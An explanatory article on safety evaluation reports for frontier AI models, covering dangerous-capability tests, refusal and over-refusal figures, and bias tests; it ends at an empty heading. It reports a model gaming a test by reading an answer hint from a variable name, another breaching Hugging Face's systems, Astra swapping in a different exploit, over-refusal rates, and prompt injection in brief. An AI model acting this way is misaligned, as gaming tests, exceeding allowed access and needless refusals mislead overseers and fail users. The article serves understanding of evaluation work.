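# Safety evaluation reports for frontier AI model releases

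## What is a safety evaluation report?

A safety evaluation report is a document that a developer publishes when it releases a large AI model. The developer describes how it tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, what it found, and which protections it put in place. Developers usually call the document a system card or a model card. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all publish them, and the longest run to more than 300 pages. The company that writes the report also built the model, wants to sell it, and does most of the testing. As is typical, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and external testers contributed the rest.

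### How developers make a model

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a private mix of public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A pretrained model can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant, so in the second stage, post-training, the developer rewards the kinds of answers it wants. The model learns most of its behavior toward users in this stage, including when to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company filters some harmful material out of the pretraining data but does most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining, because a filter cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

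During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and testing starts on these. OpenAI gave outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) access to snapshots of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. Ten started with an early version that accepted only audio and text. By the last phase, 65 were testing near-final candidates in the iPhone app.

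The release candidate is the version the developer proposes to ship. When Anthropic judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, it considers both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. A score in a card may therefore come from a slightly different model than the one the public gets. Most results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, but Anthropic tested AI research ability on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative. For biology, it reported the highest score from any snapshot.

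Developers also keep a helpful-only version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, so that testers can separate what the model can do from what it will do. If a model declines to run a propaganda campaign, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have run one. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on this task, the finished model refused, and the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed for an autonomous operation. The distinction matters because a clever prompt may get around a refusal but can't give the model an ability it lacks. Testers can still miss an ability that the model has.

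### Model families

A model family is a group of related models from one developer. Its members may differ in size and price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Anthropic similarly sorts its models into classes, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places the Sonnet class below the Opus and Mythos classes in capability.

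Members of a model family may also belong to successive generations, as Opus 5 follows Opus 4.8. But the term "family" is used loosely. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, calls GPT-5.2 "the latest model family in the GPT-5 series", using "family" for a single generation.

One underlying model can also have several product variants, with different names or settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But a shared name is only weak evidence that two products run the same model. With OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update of August, ChatGPT users got new versions of Sol and Luna, while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the July versions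 under the same names. OpenAI had to tell the versions apart by month.

### Cards, addenda, frameworks and risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's capabilities and safeguards and explaining whether it changes the company's latest overall assessment of risk. That overall assessment appears in a separate risk report, which covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of publication and discusses the protections in depth. Because a risk report is not about any one model, Anthropic does not write a new one for every release.

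Because of this division of labor, a card partly amends other documents. For instance, Anthropic concludes that the risk of Opus 5 acting against its developer's intentions is no higher than the risk described in a separate assessment for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and updated in the card for Claude Fable 5. Readers need all three documents to follow the whole argument.

An addendum is a short report that covers a new or changed model by reference to an earlier, fuller card. OpenAI often publishes addenda. Its index of cards, *Deployment safety*, lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card on GPT-6.1 Terra. Sometimes the company extends the original card instead. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and a week later added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that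 run on Astra.

Behind the cards stands the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It names the risks, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and lays down what must happen when a model reaches one. The evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with such a policy. Three of these frameworks matter most for what follows:

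- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's approach to tracking and preparing for new capabilities that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI applies it to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a set of protocols for detecting when a model attains a dangerous level of capability and for having mitigation plans ready; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page traces it from version 1.0 in May 2024 to version 3.1 in April 2026.

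Developers revise these policies, sometimes under pressure. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. A card's verdict refers to the framework version in force at the time.

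### From two pages to three hundred

The model card was originally a response to systems that worked worse for some groups of people than for others, and whose errors came to light only after release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The paper describes the case of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The proposed template had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to caveats and recommendations. TheZcentral part was test results for separate groups, by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of those groups. The paper includes completed cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic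 comments.

Each of those models does one job, but a chatbot will attempt almost anything a user asks. A list of intended uses is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with it, and the cards came to emphasize the harm a model might cause or assist. OpenAI's early system cards, for GPT-4 and its image-reading version GPT-4V in 2023, already had this emphasis. The word "system" fits because the public uses a model together with the filters and monitors around it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices and built a separate classifier (a program that sorts content into allowed and forbidden) to end the conversation if the model's voice strayed from them.

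The GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, included a scorecard that rated the model in four categories of severe risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigation. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with the first system card under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it had updated the day before. The framework now had three categories and no longer included persuasion. The main finding also changed, with OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group determining that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category.

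By 2026 some cards were as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review by a regular reader of these cards who admitted to skipping parts of this one. The September card for their successors was more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Developers also now revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name two days after publishing the 319-page card. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test. A number quoted from a card without checking the change log may therefore be out of date.

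### Inside a full report

The Claude Opus 5 card, dated July 24, 2026, has nine chapters and 193 pages. It starts with a three-page summary, followed by a brief introduction that covers training data, the people Anthropic pays to rate and attack its models, and the rules for users.

Chapter 2 applies the Responsible Scaling Policy and takes 23 pages, about an eighth of the report. The policy's thresholds depend on whether the model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, or replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to design a new one. They also depend on whether it could automate AI research or do serious damage by acting against its developer's wishes. Much of the reasoning relies on comparisons with other models. For example, Anthropic limited its biology testing to automated tests, with no trials on human participants,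 because it had concluded that Opus 5 did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.

Cybersecurity has its own chapter. Anthropic first measures how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software, then tests whether its safeguards catch people using the model to do this. For Opus 5, the safeguards let users search for flaws in source code, which helps programmers secure their own work, but block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it.

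The next two chapters deal with more everyday harm. Chapter 4 covers harmful requests, in single messages and longer conversations, along with child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. It also counts harmless requests the model wrongly refuses, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Chapter 5 covers the model working as an agent, taking actions such as running code or operating a browser. An agent can be vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

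Chapter 6 (41 pages) covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends. It uses more varied evidence than any other chapter in the card. Staff report what they saw during pilot use, monitors scan the company's internal traffic, an automated audit tests the model in many scenarios, and researchers examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic also discusses how far to trust the assessment and includes Claude's review of it. The next chapter, on model welfare, is nearly twice as long as the one on cybersecurity and includes interviews about how the model regards its own circumstances.

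The longest chapter, at 43 pages, reports scores in programming, mathematics, web search, office work, medicine and many languages. These scores are partly advertising, but they are also relevant to safety because general ability bears on the severe risks. Anthropic combines 40 benchmarks into one index for Opus 5, and in chapter 2 it uses that index to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. The card ends with a short appendix of technical notes.

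### Inside a short one

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has about 8,500 characters, a fortieth the length of the Opus 5 card. Most of it covers ordinary misuse: forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing) and harmful requests that include images. OpenAI compares each new model with its GPT-5 predecessor and reports some declines. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content.

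The GPT-5.1 addendum covers severe risks in one paragraph and gives no scores. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5 card for the assessment, continues to treat the models as High risk in biology and chemistry, and keeps the matching safeguards. It says tests of near-final snapshots showed that the models had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This approach is reasonable if GPT-5.1 differs only slightly from GPT-5 and the earlier assessment was sound, but the addendum gives readers almost no way to check either condition.

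Some updates are more detailed. For the August 2026 versions of Sol and Luna, OpenAI carried over the safeguards from the July card but included about a dozen pages of results from biology and cybersecurity capability tests of the new versions.

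## Which dangerous capabilities are tested, and how?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, or take over the work of AI research. Such tests are meant to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety and security, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The harms in question are severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

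Each developer defines its thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. Testers can't let anyone try to build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so they test something similar but harmless. They then use the result to argue that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, and the value of the result depends on how good that argument is.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test because specialists write the questions once and the developer can reuse them on every snapshot of a model, comparing the scores with those of human experts. A high score shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner would ask the right question, understand the answer and be able to act on it. A low score is somewhat more useful, provided the test drew out the model's full ability. A model that can't work out on paper why an experiment failed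 probably won't be much help in a laboratory.

Agent tasks take more resources to run. The tester gives the model tools and a goal inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and checks what it achieves. The model has to complete many steps and recover from its own mistakes. Success is often easy to verify, since an attack program either works or doesn't. But the setting is artificial and can reveal part of the answer. OpenAI found this in a since-retired test where the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five. OpenAI hadn't told the model that each group contained only one, but some snapshots inferred it from a variable name that included "single_true".

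In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model or watch it work on real targets. They can follow up on anything odd, and they may find a danger that no benchmark covers. But the results depend on who the experts are and how much time they get, and repeating the exercise on every snapshot is rarely practical.

Uplift trials are the most expensive and most realistic method. Researchers split volunteers into a group that can use the model and a group that has only the internet, give both the same task, and compare the results. The difference is the uplift, which most misuse thresholds are based on. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. The groups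 were small, with a margin of 13 points either way on each average, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that stood in for the steps of a harder project. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. These results are a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of uplift. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and OpenAI alone has released several stronger ones since. Uplift trials take so long that developers have usually replaced the models by the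 time the results appear.

Partly for this reason, recent cards rely on the cheaper methods. Anthropic ran no human trials for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI cites earlier wet-lab uplift studies in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give their results. It says further studies may change its conclusion.

Whatever the method, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model may do better with different prompts, better tools, more time or extra training. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

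### Chemical and biological weapons

The fear is that a model could give would-be attackers skills they lack. Developers distinguish amateurs trying to make a known weapon from experts trying to design a new one.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. CB-1 is the ability to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one.

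Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* critical capability levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Its weapons category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the weapons level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is harder to apply than the other companies' wording because it depends on an estimate of expected harm.

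OpenAI's hypothesis is that an amateur's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind that people pick up by doing and rarely write down. Its four tests for the High threshold are therefore question sets about troubleshooting experiments. Astra's results were as follows:

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
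| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for every test except the tacit knowledge test is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound that counts refusals as correct answers. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra scores well below the threshold, but its upper bound is above it.

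OpenAI counts Astra as over the threshold on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treats it as High. Astra surprisingly falls short on the test that uses common published protocols, which are more likely to be in its training data than the unpublished ones in TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may be saturated (models score too high for the tests to tell them apart) and is considering retiring them.

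For the Critical threshold, OpenAI now uses four tests in which the model has to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. The experiments involve relatively safe stand-ins, such as a well-studied human protein and viruses that infect bacteria. Astra fell short on all four tests. On the human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. On the bacterial viruses, the older GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the threshold than Astra did, so a generally stronger model isn't always better at this work.

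OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for the three newest of these tests, so it surveyed 14 outside experts. Unlike the question sets, these tests have no human score to compare with, so the thresholds depend heavily on expert opinion. The tests are probably better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it. Predicting the effect of a small change is easier than designing something new, so a model that fails at prediction is unlikely to succeed at design. If a model passed, OpenAI would still have to work out how much that mattered for a real weapon.

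OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 has more tests of this type. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three exploratory ones. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology, with separate grades for accuracy and novelty. The third, from Sequitur Research, is closer to an agent task than a question set, and measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

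### Cyberattack

Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic than biology tests, because a copy of a program in a sandbox has the same flaws as the copy on someone's computer.

A model is High under OpenAI's framework if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 level again depends on expected harm, here from help with high-impact attacks. Anthropic reports on cybersecurity separately from the chapter that applies its policy's thresholds.

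#### ExploitBench and its newer version

ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. It must build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark measures progress with 16 markers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt reaches the last marker, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of markers it reached across all five attempts.

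Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI thinks these results may be inflated because the models had already encountered old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a 2024 flaw and broke in through that instead.

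OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 31.5% on this version, according to an appendix that OpenAI added to the card in September. The launch announcement gives 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the 20 flaws is worth five points, so neither of Astra's figures is very precise.

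The drop from 100% to 31.5% can't be attributed entirely to memorization. ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines five attempts, while the figures for the internal version are success rates for complete exploits. The newer flaws may also be harder. Still, Astra fails to exploit recent V8 flaws more often than it succeeds, so a perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't mean it can exploit any V8 flaw it reads about.

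Astra scores modestly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original ExploitBench, but on the internal version its success rate is more than five times Sol's. The original scores therefore overstate both models' abilities and understate the difference between them. Even so, a 31.5% success rate is not reassuring. During the test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

Models can still score well on new material. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code, using 262 files made from 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 88.0% of these in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

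#### Attacks on real software

The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems, so tests that use known software flaws can't settle whether a model reaches it. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents.

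Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. Experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, which brought stricter safeguards for its development and release. The outside evidence is a little less clear. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI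 gave Astra a lot of time and many subagents, which may partly explain why its findings differ from Irregular's. The card also describes only two hardened targets in detail, while the threshold refers to many. Treating Astra as Critical still seems safer, given how little human help it needed.

### AI research

A model that could do AI research might make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. It would also do this work inside the company that is supposed to control it. Google DeepMind now puts research ability and misalignment in one risk category, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

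Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress and whether the model could substitute for the company's own researchers.

For the pace test, Anthropic uses its combined benchmark index. If the pace doubled, scores on the index should start to climb about twice as fast from one model to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's capabilities were on the expected trend line. A steeper line would not be enough to show that AI was the cause, because progress can also speed up when a company buys more chips, hires more people or has a good idea. The test also gives a late warning, since an acceleration has to last for a while before anyone can call it sustained, and by then the company already has the resulting models.

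The substitution test could give an earlier warning, because a model might be able to do a researcher's job before the trend line moves. It requires judging a whole job, including deciding what to work on and noticing when a result looks wrong, so no single score can settle it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Outsiders can't easily check such a judgment, although Anthropic says METR's testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with its conclusions. The test would also miss a model that makes every researcher twice as productive but can't replace any of them. The pace test should eventually detect that speedup, which is a good reason to use both.

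Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a similar pair of levels. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

OpenAI also bases its thresholds on effects on research. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. This could be shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

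But the tests in OpenAI's Astra card measure performance on separate tasks:

- **Debugging.** The model looks for the cause of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High.
- **Chip programming.** The model writes and speeds up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
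- **Pretraining.** The model gets one processor and tries to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its score is the fraction of the original training time that it eliminates, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Post-training.** The model has five hours to improve a raw open-source model. It scores 0 if the raw model gets no better and 1 if it matches the version that professionals tuned. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions.
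- **Machine learning competitions.** The model attempts 72 problems, many from recent public contests.

These tests are easier to repeat and compare than Anthropic's judgments, and they can show improvement long before the pace of progress changes. But it is hard to tell from the scores whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI notes that success on the small pretraining task doesn't show that a model can design and run training at full scale. Fixing a bug also doesn't show that a model would know which experiment to run next. Anthropic's tests are closer to the outcome people worry about, but they are slower and depend more on the company's judgment. It would help if each company reported both kinds of evidence in the same form.

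### Harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Anthropic tests whether its models could run a propaganda campaign, but as part of its work on ordinary misuse.

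Manipulation is expensive to test because a realistic test needs human participants. Testers can check in a sandbox whether an exploit works, but a message is persuasive only if it changes somebody's mind. They also can't ethically push participants toward a seriously harmful belief or action.

### Current ratings

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly in the second half of 2026. EconoTimes reported the November ratings in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

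| Model | Release | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

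The Sol line's cybersecurity rating rose from High to Critical in eight weeks. Its biological rating didn't change, which fits the outside evidence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no clear jump in biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform each rating from those it includes only for information.

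Anthropic's ratings don't translate directly into OpenAI's. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low and considered the model still well below its human researchers and engineers.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The alert threshold is set lower to warn the company before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so these ratings are best read as a minimum for their current models' capabilities.

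## How is a model's handling of harmful requests and attacks tested?

Developers test how a model responds to harmful requests and attacks separately from its capabilities, because even a model with no dangerous capabilities can give a suicidal teenager harmful advice.

### Single requests

The simplest test sends the model one harmful prompt and checks whether the reply helps with the harm. Anthropic runs this test in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 96.34% of the prompts, a slightly lower rate than other recent Claude models. Many of the extra failures appear to come from harm-reduction advice on illegal drugs and disordered eating, which occasionally included too much practical detail, such as numeric targets tailored to the user.

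OpenAI scores safe completion, meaning that the model's response and actions stay within policy. A model can pass without refusing, for example by answering only the harmless part of a question. The main test set resembles difficult conversations from real ChatGPT use, and OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.703 on gore, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles three in ten conversations involving gore, because the test cases were chosen for their difficulty.

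OpenAI has also tried to estimate how often its models fail in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took conversations representative of recent traffic, without identifying details, and had the new model write a new last reply for each. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. The hard set is still better for comparing models, because failures in ordinary use are too rare to show much difference between them.

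### Refusal and over-refusal

Developers pair refusal scores with scores for over-refusal (the rejection of harmless requests), so that a model can't do well through caution alone. Anthropic uses a second set of prompts on the same 16 policy areas, all sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer. These are the results for the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model):

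| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |

Each row could be a point on a chart with safety on one axis and helpfulness on the other. A model that does better on one and no worse on the other is a Pareto improvement. Fable 5 is a Pareto improvement over Sonnet 5 because it does better on both. Opus 5 is not a Pareto improvement over Opus 4.8, because it refuses fewer harmless requests but also helps with more harmful ones. It is more permissive, but the numbers don't show that it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

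OpenAI publishes a chart of this kind and reports that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-5.5. But the chart combines many topics, and biology is an exception. Astra's safety score on the most severe biology prompts was 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside tester, found the same pattern with Astra's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. This may well be a good tradeoff given the stakes in biology, but the overall chart doesn't show it.

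### Long conversations

People don't always reveal what they want in their first message, so developers also test whole conversations. At Anthropic, policy experts write a description of a user, including their goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

Tests that use long conversations find problems that single prompts miss. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 gave a harmless reply to 99.28% of single risky prompts but handled only 69% of the long conversations appropriately. The other recent Claude models scored between 54% and 63%, with margins of error too wide to rank them reliably. Anthropic's experts read the transcripts and found that Opus 5's replies were often too long and circuitous for someone in crisis. It sometimes suggested replacing one means of self-harm with another, a clinically contested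 strategy, and was more likely than Opus 4.8 to speculate about diagnoses. In other areas, it tended to fail when the user presented a request as fiction or a mockup.

OpenAI also uses simulated users for conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It scores a model by the share of its messages that comply with policy, and reports a score of 0.913 for GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 69%, because one bad message fails an entire conversation in Anthropic's test but only slightly lowers the score in OpenAI's.

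### Children and teenagers

Tests labeled "child safety" mostly concern adults who might use a model to exploit children. Opus 5 scored 100% on Anthropic's single-prompt tests and handled 86% of the long conversations appropriately. In one long conversation, a user asked for research on how abusers groom children. The model treated the request as well-intentioned and gave a detailed account of the abusers' tactics, framed as prevention. It refused later, once the user's bad intent became more apparent.

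Anthropic's own chatbot, claude.ai, is only for adults, but ChatGPT has teenage users, and OpenAI has gradually added tests that bear on how its models treat them. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI introduced test sets for users of any age on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and on mental health. The mental health set covers situations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In May 2026, the GPT-5.5 Instant card mentioned extra content protections for users who may be under 18, but gave no separate scores for them.

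The GPT-6 Astra card reports separate tests for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The rules for these users are stricter than for adults. For example, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

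Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections on, but ChatGPT applies those protections only when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. The scores therefore don't measure how Astra responds to a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as an adult.

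### Bias

To test political even-handedness, Anthropic gives the model 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy. A Claude model then judges whether the two replies are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether either is a refusal. On claude.ai, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of cases, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8, and refused less often. One weakness of this test is that the grader may share the political blind spots of the model it grades, since both are Claude models.

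Anthropic tests for social stereotypes with a public benchmark called BBQ. In one question, the model reads about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and must say who was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and Opus 5 got every question of this type right. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, and the model's accuracy on this version fell to 81.6%. Its mistakes leaned slightly against stereotypes, which suggests that a model can overcorrect for bias. For example, when told that a family on welfare skipped a parent–teacher conference and a well-off family attended, it wouldn't say which family ignored its children's education.

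OpenAI looks for bias in how a model treats its user. The user introduces themselves with a typically male or female name and then asks for something ordinary, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessors on this test.

### Health advice and factual errors

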